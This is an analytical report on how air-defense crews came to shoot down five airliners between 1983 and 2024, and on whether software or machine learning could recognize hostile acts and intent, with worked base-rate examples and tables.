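In the United States, the political argument is now mostly against tight rules. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told hundreds of generals and admirals on 30 September 2025 that American forces would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *READ* has the full transcript, and Just Security quotes his promise of "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He repeated the phrase on 2 March 2026 at a briefing on Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

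Hegseth and Sagan are partly talking about different situations, because Hegseth is mostly concerned with winning wars and Sagan was writing about avoiding them. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) responds that the rules tie decisions about force to strategy, law and managing escalation. Human Rights Watch is more worried about civilians in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), because Hegseth has also weakened the military posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance with the laws of war.

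Tight rules have caused disputes before. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal encouraged "courageous restraint", and his successor, David Petraeus, revised the policy after much criticism. *Not Business as Usual*, from the British defense institute RUSI, calls such debates healthy in themselves but finds Hegseth's version more troubling, partly because he had removed a number of military lawyers. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth has also told Congress the military will soon have a command for autonomous warfare.

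Looser rules do not always mean that junior officers decide more. In a discussion published by the Reagan Foundation, Hegseth said he believed in leaving decisions to local commanders as much as possible, but that when the first American strike in the Caribbean was imminent, he had taken the decision "up to my level".

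## Why have air defenses on high alert shot down airliners?

Air-defense crews who shot down airliners mostly believed they were firing at something else. Soviet officers in 1983 thought they had found an American spy plane, the crew of an American cruiser in 1988 reported the airliner as a fighter, and an Iranian missile operator in 2020 apparently took an airliner for a missile. These three shootdowns, along with those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 in 2024, killed 1,071 people. In each case the defenders were fighting, expecting an attack, or under pressure not to let another intruder through.

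These shootdowns resulted from different kinds of failure, which need different remedies. Sometimes a crew misidentified the airliner and then followed its rules, so the mistake passed every later check. A second officer's approval is little help in such cases if he sees only the label the crew has chosen. In Tehran, by Iran's account, an operator fired without the permission he needed. Better radar doesn't stop a crew from doing that. Several of the airliners were in airspace that a government had left open although it knew of the danger.

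### Two hours to identify a Boeing 747

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, flying from Anchorage to Seoul, drifted far off its route and crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin, both Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, investigated twice. In 1993, after Russia handed over the flight recorders, it concluded that the pilots had flown a constant heading for hours without noticing their mistake.

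Soviet radar crews had followed the plane for more than two hours, so a shortage of time doesn't explain this error as it does many others in air defense. An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet officers assumed the intruder was the same aircraft. They were also under pressure, because US Navy planes had flown over a Soviet-held island that April and Moscow had reportedly disciplined officers for failing to respond.

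General Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded an air base on Sakhalin, ordered the attack. In the transcripts ICAO published, a superior told him to make sure the plane wasn't civilian, and Kornukov dismissed the idea because the plane had already flown over Kamchatka. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that the plane's navigation lights were on. He fired warning bursts from his cannon but had no tracer rounds, so the airliner's pilots probably saw nothing. Nobody called them on the civilian distress frequency. Osipovich said years later that he had seen rows of windows and hadn't told his controllers, because they didn't ask.

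ICAO found that the Soviet command had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the plane, although some doubt about its identity apparently remained. The requirement to identify an intruder before using force failed because the command relied on the border crossing instead of evidence about what the aircraft was.

In 1984, ICAO's members adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, that bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment can restrain a government that knows a plane is civilian, but it doesn't prevent a crew from firing on an airliner it has mistaken for something else.

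### The cruiser whose computer had the right answer

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his findings with comments from two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe.

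The crew had good reason to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Fogarty also lists the memory of the *Stark*, whose crew had failed to fire at an attacking aircraft the year before. During the gun battle, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information center, the room from which the captain commands the ship in battle.

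An operator on the ship first labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. About three minutes later, another operator announced that it might be an F-14. He had seen a military IFF reply with a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. But his console picked up replies only from a set distance, and that setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected. It stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. The ship's main combat computer recorded only a civilian code, 6760, for Flight 655 from takeoff until the missiles hit.

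Other evidence that the plane was an airliner was ambiguous or badly displayed. The ship's crew had a schedule of commercial flights, but this one had left 27 minutes late. It was inside its air corridor, which was 20 nautical miles wide, but more than 3 miles from the center. The large screen in front of the captain's air-defense adviser showed the corridor as a single line, and the captain, Will Rogers, believed airliners normally flew down the middle.

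The most puzzling error came in the last minute, when a petty officer responsible for passing on information about contacts reported that the plane was descending. According to the US Department of Defense, the ship's radar data showed it climbing steadily, through 10,000 feet at a distance of 20 miles and 12,000 feet at 14 miles, to 13,500 feet when the first missile reached it. The petty officer repeated his report whenever the voice circuit was free and was eventually yelling. Three other people in the room also believed the plane was descending, although not necessarily independently. The petty officer's own console would have shown a climb. The adviser had a similar display directly in front of him but passed the report to Rogers without looking at it. He later explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

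A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have read out the falling distance, which others heard as a falling altitude, or confused the two numbers himself. Several of the crew certainly misremembered the plane's altitude. They recalled it at about 7,800 feet before the missiles hit, but the data show it at that height 33 seconds afterwards, when it was falling into the sea.

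### Why the other checks didn't help

Rogers had intended to engage the reported F-14 at 20 miles if it didn't turn away, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He also asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to concur. Less did, and told him to warn the aircraft first. But Less had no usable live data from the *Vincennes*, so he could not check Rogers's mistaken report of an F-14 before approving the attack. When an officer in the combat information center jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment.

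The warnings were also a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile. The ship's crew sent some of them on a military distress frequency, which airliners don't normally monitor, and addressed several to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists seven warnings on that frequency, more than Fogarty's summary does. The others went out on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to it because they were busy with their climb and with two air traffic control centers. He also found the wording ambiguous, because a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing* reports that ICAO found only one challenge was specifically coded for the airliner, and that the *Vincennes* could not hear the pilots talking to air traffic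 control. The coded challenge was probably the last one on the civilian frequency, which the frigate USS *Sides* sent.

The *Sides* was about 18 miles away and tracking the same plane. Its captain judged it was no threat, partly because of where it was going and because it wasn't transmitting like a fighter. At least two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight, and one observer remembered people shouting that it was commercial. The *Sides* was under less pressure than the *Vincennes*, since the plane wasn't heading toward it and nobody was shooting at it. The published timeline, which is partly censored, includes no message telling Rogers what the *Sides*' crew believed.

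The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's combat system, he might not have fired. Crist thought that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single correction would have changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way because it was closing on the ship, had come from a military airfield during a battle, and did not answer. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to suspect the contact because he never received proof to the contrary.

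Crowe had some reason to defend the decision, because he had told the public soon after the shootdown that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its corridor. Fogarty contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe's argument is still troubling because, if he was right, the crew could have read every instrument correctly and still killed 290 people. The airliner's pilot would have had to prove that the plane was not a threat, which is the burden that weapons free puts on an unidentified pilot. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

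The ship's location is also disputed. In its pleading before the International Court of Justice, Iran said the plane was in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. The crew had said in its warnings that the *Vincennes* was in international waters, but Crowe conceded in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

### Counting the alert twice

A crew that has received a warning of attack is right to be more suspicious than one that hasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of attackers ignore a radio challenge and so do 30 percent of airliners. An unanswered challenge then triples the odds that an aircraft is attacking. If 1 departure in 1,000 from an airfield is normally an attack, the silence raises the chance to only about 3 in 1,000. If intelligence reports raise that starting chance to 1 in 5 today, the same silence raises it to 43 percent.

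A warning of an attack can mislead a captain when it also changes what his crew report seeing. If a crew member who expects an attacker misreads a climb as a descent, and the captain treats that report as independent evidence of an attack, he counts the warning twice. Four people on the same voice circuit may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Experience in the Gulf encouraged US crews to overestimate how common attackers were. US ships there issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, according to the US Department of Defense. A sailor who remembered those challenges would expect the next one to involve a military aircraft. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and ships' crews rarely had a reason to challenge them, so the challenges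 were a poor guide to which aircraft were flying.

Alerts also change what a crew fears being blamed for. After an intruder gets through, as in the Kurils in April 1983, or a ship fails to defend itself, as the *Stark* did, officers have a recent example of what waiting can lead to, but few will have seen the consequences of firing at an airliner.

### A launch without permission in Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at US bases in Iraq in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defenses waited for a counterstrike. The US aviation regulator barred American airlines from Iranian airspace, but Iran kept it open, according to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*. A few hours later, an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv,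 killing all 176 people on board. Several days later, Iran admitted firing and said it had mistaken the plane for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

According to Iran, the first error was that the crew had not properly realigned the system after the unit's recent move. Iran's *Factual Report* puts the error at 107 degrees, which its final report changed to 105. At 02:43:56 universal time, the operator detected a target at a bearing of 250 degrees on a course of 52 degrees, so it appeared to be west-southwest of him and heading northeast. Subtracting 107 degrees from both numbers puts the aircraft to the southeast, heading northwest, which fits an airliner that had just left Tehran's main international airport. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) explains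 that the error made the departing plane look like a hostile aircraft or missile heading for Tehran.

The operator was supposed to verify the target with a coordination center and get its approval before firing. He tried to report the target but did not get through. At 02:44:41, 45 seconds after the detection, he fired without a reply, according to the Iranian text that OPSGROUP quotes. He then fired a second missile. The Iranian investigators say firing without a reply broke the procedure for a lost link, which seems to have been stricter than the American doctrine on independent operation.

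Approval from the center was the control most likely to catch the error, because the officers there did not rely on the unit's misaligned radar. The Air Defense Coordination Center had cleared the flight to depart, according to AIN. If that was the center the operator tried and failed to reach, the officers there already knew that an airliner was taking off. The plane was also flying normally and broadcasting its identity and position.

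The rule exists for situations in which an operator hears nothing from his superiors and nobody can correct him. He might understandably break it if he believes that a cruise missile is seconds from the capital and concludes that his superiors would want him to fire.

Canada lost many citizens and residents in the crash, and its government set up a forensic team to examine Iran's explanation. The team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* calls the explanation incomplete. Iran put most of the blame on one operator, but military experts told the team that his immediate command would have been responsible for overseeing him. *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the team's work, argues that an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious to that command. Other flights had left the same airport that morning, and identification procedures very likely required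 the unit to contact its command several times, so someone should have noticed that airliners were appearing in the wrong part of the sky.

Iran left its military findings out of the final report, so outsiders can't check when the link failed or what the operator's superiors knew. *Operator Action #1* notes that Iran also did not say where the coordination center was or how it fitted into the chain of command. Calling this a "bypassed gate" therefore relies largely on the account of the government whose forces fired. If senior officers knew about the misalignment or approved the shot, the failure occurred higher in the chain of command.

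### Airspace that stayed open

The simplest way to protect airliners is to keep them out of places where air defense crews are ready to fire. The state that controls the airspace normally makes this decision, and can do so hours or days before anyone has to identify a contact. Iran could have closed the airspace around Tehran on the night of its missile strike. Its investigators said a change in the air defenses' "alertness level" had instead allowed scheduled flights to resume, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

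Closing only part of the airspace over eastern Ukraine did not protect airliners in 2014. Russian-backed separatists had been shooting down Ukrainian military aircraft for weeks, and Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting to civilian flights below 32,000 feet. On 17 July, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 crossed the area at 33,000 feet. A Buk missile, which can reach well above that height, destroyed it and killed all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely. It counted 160 airliners that flew over eastern Ukraine on the day of the crash before the authorities closed the rest of the airspace.

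International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade but have not publicly identified the crew or the person who ordered the shot. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia for their part in deploying the launcher, and considered it likely that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. The launcher was apparently operating without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally support it. It can find and hit an aircraft on its own, but its crew then sees only part of the sky. Its IFF equipment is designed to recognize friendly military aircraft, not to read an airliner's transponder. Whatever its rules, the crew therefore had little means of telling that a high-flying contact was civilian.

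ICAO's governing council ruled in May 2025 that Russia had breached its duty to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft, and the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible that July. Russia denies responsibility and has appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice.

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, while air defenses there were responding to Ukrainian drones. Something damaged the Embraer 190, and its pilots flew across the Caspian Sea before it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. The Kremlin first blamed birds, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). A later interim report from Kazakhstan said that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage but that investigators could not establish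 where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

Russian President Vladimir Putin first apologized without admitting fault. In October 2025, according to the Uzbek news site Yuz.uz, he acknowledged that Russian air defenses had brought the plane down and said that two missiles had exploded near it without hitting it directly. Russian investigators nevertheless closed their case without charging anyone, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Katastrofa samolotu Azerbaijan Airlines*. On 15 April 2026, Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that includes compensation. Azerbaijan's English text of the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system", while TASS, the Russian state news agency, translated the phrase as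 an "unintentional strike".

Neither version explains what happened. A crew may have mistaken the plane for a drone, a missile aimed at a drone may have exploded too close to the plane, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026) lists a Pantsir-S, a Russian short-range air-defense system, and electronic warfare among the preliminary findings. On 1 May 2026, Kazakhstan's commission was still working on its final report, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, blames poor coordination for letting a passenger plane enter an area where air defenses were active, a criticism that holds whichever explanation of the firing is correct.

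Governments may hesitate to close airspace because a closure strands passengers, costs money and may reveal that the military expects an attack or is about to launch one. The United States could not close the airspace over the Gulf in 1988 because it didn't control it. It had warned pilots in September 1987, but few airlines changed their routes. After the shootdown, Fogarty proposed that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a ship would be unlikely to see them as a threat. This would have kept them above most of what the navy worried about, but height gives little protection against a large missile, as the shootdown of Flight 17 shows.

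Directing air traffic by radio after it arrives in the area can also create a risk of collision. In June 1988, a British Airways pilot near Dubai turned on instructions from the USS *Halyburton* and almost collided with another airliner.

A closure can also increase the danger to an aircraft that enters by mistake, because air defense crews then assume that anything inside is hostile. The main evidence against Korean Air Lines 007 was its presence in forbidden airspace. Closing airspace therefore protects airliners whose pilots know about the closure and can navigate around it, but lost aircraft need a separate procedure.

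### Would a machine have stopped the shot?

A computer on the *Vincennes* could have exposed the errors with two simple checks of information the ship already had. It could have compared the spoken reports of a descent with the radar data and flagged the contradiction. It could also have rejected the F-14 label because the military IFF reply did not come from the airliner's position. Crowe recommended something close to the first check, a large display showing whether a contact was climbing or descending. Whether Rogers would have held his fire if the errors had been caught depends on whether Fogarty or Crowe was right. A machine applying Crowe's reasoning, with the correct altitude and code and without fear, might still have fired at an approaching aircraft that did not answer.

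A lock that prevented any launch without an authenticated order would have saved the airliner in Tehran, provided that the operator could not override it and nobody in authority gave the order. But the lock would also stop a unit from shooting at a real cruise missile that arrived during a radio failure, and an enemy who jammed the link could disable every battery at once.

Software that only classified the target would probably have repeated the Tehran mistake, because the misaligned radar would have led it to calculate a course toward the city. Automated systems have made similar errors, as when Patriot missile batteries misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003. A useful check would have needed a source that didn't depend on the radar's alignment. The airliner was broadcasting its position, so a receiver could have shown it at the same distance as the supposed missile but in a direction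 about 107 degrees away. The radar would have shown nothing at the broadcast position. Comparing the broadcast and radar positions of an earlier departure could have revealed the misalignment before Flight 752 took off.

Whether a machine would have protected Flight 007 depends largely on what it was set to check. If it required only that an unidentified aircraft had crossed the Soviet border, it would have allowed the shot, but if it required evidence of the aircraft's type, the controllers might have had to ask Osipovich what he could see. The Buk launcher in Ukraine had too little information for a classifier to work with, but a lock against firing into airspace still open to airliners would have protected Flight 17, if the people who sent the launcher had wanted one. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether a machine would have protected Flight 8243, because the public evidence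 doesn't establish whether a person chose to fire.

A rule against firing at any aircraft using a civilian code in a civilian corridor would have saved Flight 655, but attackers could exploit it by using the same codes and corridors. Fogarty recorded that Iranian military aircraft used civilian codes and sometimes followed airline routes, and that Iraqi aircraft flew along air routes on their way to attack ships. Procedural identification has the same weakness. A navy that adopted the rule would accept more danger to its ships in exchange for less danger to passengers, a choice for a government to make before the ships sail.

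These five cases can't show how often crews or machines make such mistakes, because each was chosen because it ended in a shootdown. Calculating an error rate would also require counts of the airliners that crews on alert correctly left alone and of the shots that a second check prevented, and nobody has published either.

| Flight | Deaths | Alert state | Identification evidence available | Who held authority | Time available | What failed |
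|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | Pressure after an earlier intrusion | Navigation lights; a fighter pilot close enough to see windows | Soviet regional commanders | More than two hours | Officers assumed it was a spy plane and did not complete the identification |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Gun battle; warning of a holiday attack | Civilian code, steady climb, position inside an air corridor | The ship's captain, with his superior's agreement | About 7 minutes from detection; less than 4 for the captain | A wrong identification passed every later check |
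| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | War; separatists attacking military aircraft | Civilian transponder and route, which a lone launcher could not read | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Probable misidentification; airspace open above 32,000 feet |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Expected US counterstrike | Civilian transponder; a cleared departure | A coordination center | 45 seconds from detection to launch | By Iran's account, the operator fired without approval; airspace left open |
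| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | 38 | Drone attack on Grozny | A scheduled flight; what the crew could see is not public | Not publicly established | Not publicly established | Airspace left open; cause of the firing unexplained |

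## Can a machine recognize a hostile act or hostile intent?

Software can often recognize a hostile act, such as a missile launch, because the act leaves physical evidence. Hostile intent is harder to recognize because a program can only score signs such as course, speed and radio silence, which harmless aircraft and boats often show too. Real attackers are also so rare in peacetime that even a very accurate program would raise mostly false alarms.

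### What the two terms mean

The US definitions are broader than the words suggest. In the standing rules released by the Department of Defense, a hostile act is force used against US forces or designated persons or property, or force that directly impedes the mission of US forces, including their recovery of personnel or vital government property. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same people or property, or the threat of force to impede the mission.

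The last part of that definition leaves out the word "imminent". Read literally, it could cover a threat to obstruct a US mission next week. The requirement that force be necessary does little to narrow the definition, because under the rules force is necessary whenever someone demonstrates hostile intent.

Where the rules do use "imminent", the word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts they know at the time. The same document has a stricter definition for troops who support operations against drug traffickers, which requires all available facts to indicate that something is about to happen. That definition determines when troops must stay away, not when they may fire. Neither definition gives a number of seconds. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling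 Tough Choices* (2016) cites an article by Major Eric Montalvo, a US officer, who asks in its title when "imminent" stopped meaning "immediate".

US forces may use force in self-defense, and pursue an attacker, only while the other side continues its hostile acts or still shows hostile intent. A machine would therefore have to recognize when hostile intent has ended. For example, an aircraft that turns away may be leaving or preparing to attack again.

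Other countries set different limits on self-defense. Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, compared how American, French, German and British forces applied self-defense in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. Most European countries base a soldier's right of self-defense on their domestic law, which usually requires a more direct threat than the American rules do. Their soldiers need separate permission under the ROE to respond to a hostile act or hostile intent, and in Afghanistan they often did not have it. Cole and colleagues also note that some nations connect the two terms with accomplishing the mission rather than with self-defense.

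According to secondhand accounts, NATO also treats hostile intent separately from self-defense. Its measure on hostile intent permits force against threats that don't yet amount to an imminent attack, and governments can withhold that permission.

A French commander gave Gaston an example of how much the choice of definition matters. A shepherd watches a convoy leave its base and talks on his phone, apparently reporting its position. The commander called this a clear hostile act but said he would not have given the order to shoot, though he thought many other contingents would have fired. Even if software recognized the shepherd, the phone and the convoy perfectly, someone would still have to specify whose rules it should apply.

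International law doesn't settle the disagreement. According to Gaston (2019), in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium*, humanitarian law contains no provision on soldiers' self-defense, and few states have fully explained their basis for it. In *Hostile intent and civilian protection*, an interview published by PHAP, an association of humanitarian professionals, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty says the rule on hostile intent comes from national ROE. She argues that troops could apply it in a way that protects civilians without weakening their own right of self-defense.

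### Why an act is easier to detect than an intent

A hostile act is an event that sensors may be able to record. When an aircraft launches a missile, a heat sensor may detect the flash, and radar may show a second, faster object leaving the first. A computer can then calculate where the missile is heading. Some hostile acts are harder to recognize. If a boat drags its anchor across a cable, it may be obstructing a mission by force, or its captain may be careless, and the sensor data could be the same in both cases.

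Before an attack, a crew has only indirect evidence of intent. Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies straight toward a ship and doesn't answer the radio. The pilot may be attacking, trying to frighten the crew, testing how the ship reacts, or listening to another frequency. The Department of Defense tells commanders to consider whether the pilot is defecting, lost or in distress, or whether the plane has been hijacked, before they fire at it in self-defense. Any of these could produce a track that looks threatening.

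The department lists examples of behavior that might show hostile intent but withheld nearly all of them from the public copy. One remaining fragment says that missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent when", and the rest is blank. Even the full lists wouldn't give a programmer a complete test, because the instruction says that no list can define hostile intent in every case. It describes the list for space operations as examples, not a checklist.

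Commanders must also consider intelligence and political and military circumstances, which don't appear on a radar screen. For example, a bomber might fly toward the same patrol ship every Tuesday and turn back 50 kilometers away, so the captain expects it to turn. If the bomber's government issued an ultimatum on Monday night, the same track at the same speed would be much more alarming. A program could take the ultimatum into account only if someone had entered it and decided how much weight to give it.

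### How threat evaluation software scores the evidence

Threat evaluation software combines such signs, usually called cues, into a rating of how dangerous a contact seems. After the attack on the *Stark* and the *Vincennes*'s shootdown of an airliner, the US Navy began to study how crews judge threats, and it produced much of the early public research. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes a series of studies that combined task analysis, experiments and cognitive modeling. The participants were navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defense roles on ships with the Aegis combat system.

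The researchers identified 18 cues, though participants typically used 6 to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six cues with the highest weights were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to an airline route, and the signals from its radar. Speed, course, distance and recent maneuvers were among the other twelve.

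Most of the top six cues mainly indicate what an aircraft is, and only indirectly what its pilot intends to do. An enemy patrol plane on a routine peacetime flight could therefore get a high threat rating without showing any hostile intent. Threat ratings still help a crew with 40 contacts decide which to watch first, but a high rating doesn't satisfy the legal test for firing in self-defense.

Participants appeared to begin with a guess about the type of aircraft, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template. The template for an airliner includes a range of normal values for each relevant cue and a baseline threat rating. Participants then compared the aircraft with their template. When something didn't fit, they offered an explanation about 36 percent of the time, for example by suggesting a different cause for the data or guessing at the pilot's purpose. The researchers found no evidence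 that anyone switched templates when the data conflicted with their first one. Someone who started with "fighter" would apparently keep that template and interpret the data to fit it.

The researchers then wrote an algorithm that copies this process. It starts from the template's baseline rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, and adjusts it for each cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2, while 500 knots adds 1.8. With a hypothetical baseline of 3, speed alone would raise the slower aircraft's rating to 3.2 and the faster one's to 4.8.

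The algorithm always checks the six main cues first and looks at the others only if one of the six is unexpected. This saves effort, but it also means that an opponent who wants to appear harmless may need to imitate only those six.

The algorithm's ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.708, and Liebhaber and Feher report that it stayed within the range of variation among the experts. But the significance level they give implies a comparison of only about ten aircraft, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about half of the variation in the ratings. The comparison also measured whether the algorithm agreed with the experts, not whether the experts were right. If experts tend to keep their first guess too long, an algorithm that agrees with them may do the same. The algorithm also rated enemy aircraft higher than friendly ones, but that tests identification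 more than intent.

Air-defense officers told the researchers that they distrusted a numerical threat rating because it implied more precision than the evidence supported. Liebhaber and Feher therefore proposed a display that would rate threats only as high, medium or low. It would list the evidence for and against the rating and show how much each cue contributed. An officer could see that a "high" rating depended almost entirely on one altitude reading, and check that reading.

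### What machine learning adds

Researchers have since applied machine learning to the same problem. A neural network can use a sequence of positions, speeds and radar signals to classify an aircraft's track into categories such as attack, reconnaissance or feint. Nobody has to set the weight of each cue by hand, and the network can also use patterns over time that a fixed list of cues would miss.

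The main difficulty in training a machine to recognize hostile acts or intent is finding examples. Few navies have recorded many real attacks, and they keep most of those recordings secret. Researchers commonly simulate tracks instead and have experts label them. A network that does well on such data has learned how the experts believe attackers behave. A real opponent may behave differently, especially one who has studied the same research.

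Civilian ships provide much more data because many of them broadcast their position. A program can learn the normal traffic patterns in a strait and flag vessels that depart from them. But a smuggler, a yacht with a broken engine and a captain avoiding a storm would also be flagged, so this kind of software is better for selecting vessels for an officer to examine than for deciding which ones to fire on.

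The movements of a drone swarm may be better evidence of intent than those of any single drone. Twenty drones that approach from different directions and would all arrive in the same second are probably coordinating, which is good evidence of a plan. The plan may not be hostile, since a survey company's drones also coordinate. Some of the twenty may be decoys, and the relevant intent is that of whoever launched them, perhaps hours earlier and far away.

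### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a classifier assesses 10,000 contacts in a strait, of which 5 are hostile. It flags 99 percent of the hostile contacts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and real systems may be much worse. The classifier will flag about 5 hostile contacts and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms are real, even though the manufacturer can truthfully call it 99 percent accurate.

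The reason is that harmless contacts outnumber attackers by 1,999 to 1. An alarm is strong evidence of an attacker, since attackers are 99 times as likely to trigger one as harmless contacts are, but the odds are still about 20 to 1 that the contact is harmless.

If half of the contacts were hostile, the same classifier would flag 4,950 attackers and 50 harmless contacts, and 99 percent of its alarms would be real. Software with the same error rates could therefore be useful in a closed combat zone but dangerous in a shipping lane. Anyone relying on a published accuracy figure needs to know how common attackers were in the test and how common they will be where the system operates.

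For half of the alarms in the peacetime strait to be real, the designers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent, or 1 harmless contact in 2,000. If the classifier examined 6,000 representative harmless contacts without a false alarm, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was no higher than that. But to confirm that it catches 99 percent of attackers, they would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss, and no navy is likely to have recorded that many of the right kind.

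Soldiers at checkpoints have faced a similar problem. General Stanley McChrystal said that his forces in Afghanistan had "shot an amazing number of people" and that none had proven to be a real threat, according to *Dangerous feelings*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). By the coalition's own data, such incidents were the greatest single cause of civilian casualties. A US commander told Gaston about cases in which soldiers fired at a speeding car and later found that the driver had been taking a pregnant woman to the hospital. Few drivers are suicide bombers, so most of those who speed toward a checkpoint have some other reason.

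### What a warning adds, and how long it takes

A crew can improve these odds by asking the contact to do something that an attacker is less likely to do. Suppose the crew radios the roughly 105 contacts that the classifier flagged. As in the earlier example, 90 percent of attackers and 30 percent of harmless contacts ignore the query. The crew then warns the silent contacts to turn away, and 95 percent of the remaining attackers keep coming, but only 10 percent of the harmless contacts do. Finally, a friendly aircraft inspects the contacts that are still coming and clears 95 percent of the harmless ones.

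| Step | Time taken | Harmless contacts still suspected | Attackers still suspected | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags the contact | Almost none | 100 | 5.0 | 5% |
| It ignores a radio query | 20 seconds | 30 | 4.5 | 13% |
| It ignores a warning to turn away | 60 seconds | 3 | 4.2 | 59% |
| A friendly aircraft can't clear it | 5 minutes | 0.15 | 4.2 | 97% |

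The query and the warning together take 80 seconds and raise the share of real attackers from 5 to 59 percent. In that time, a boat traveling at 20 meters per second covers 1.6 kilometers, which most ships can allow, and an aircraft at 250 meters per second covers 20 kilometers. The cruise missile arrives 83 seconds after detection, so the two steps would use almost all the available time, and a missile can't respond to either of them.

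The visual check adds 5 minutes, during which the aircraft flies another 75 kilometers. If the crew detects the aircraft at 80 kilometers, they can query and warn it but can't wait for the visual check.

Every step also lets some attackers through. By the end, about 15 percent of the original five attackers have avoided suspicion, mostly by answering the radio query. An opponent that knows the procedure would tell its pilots to answer.

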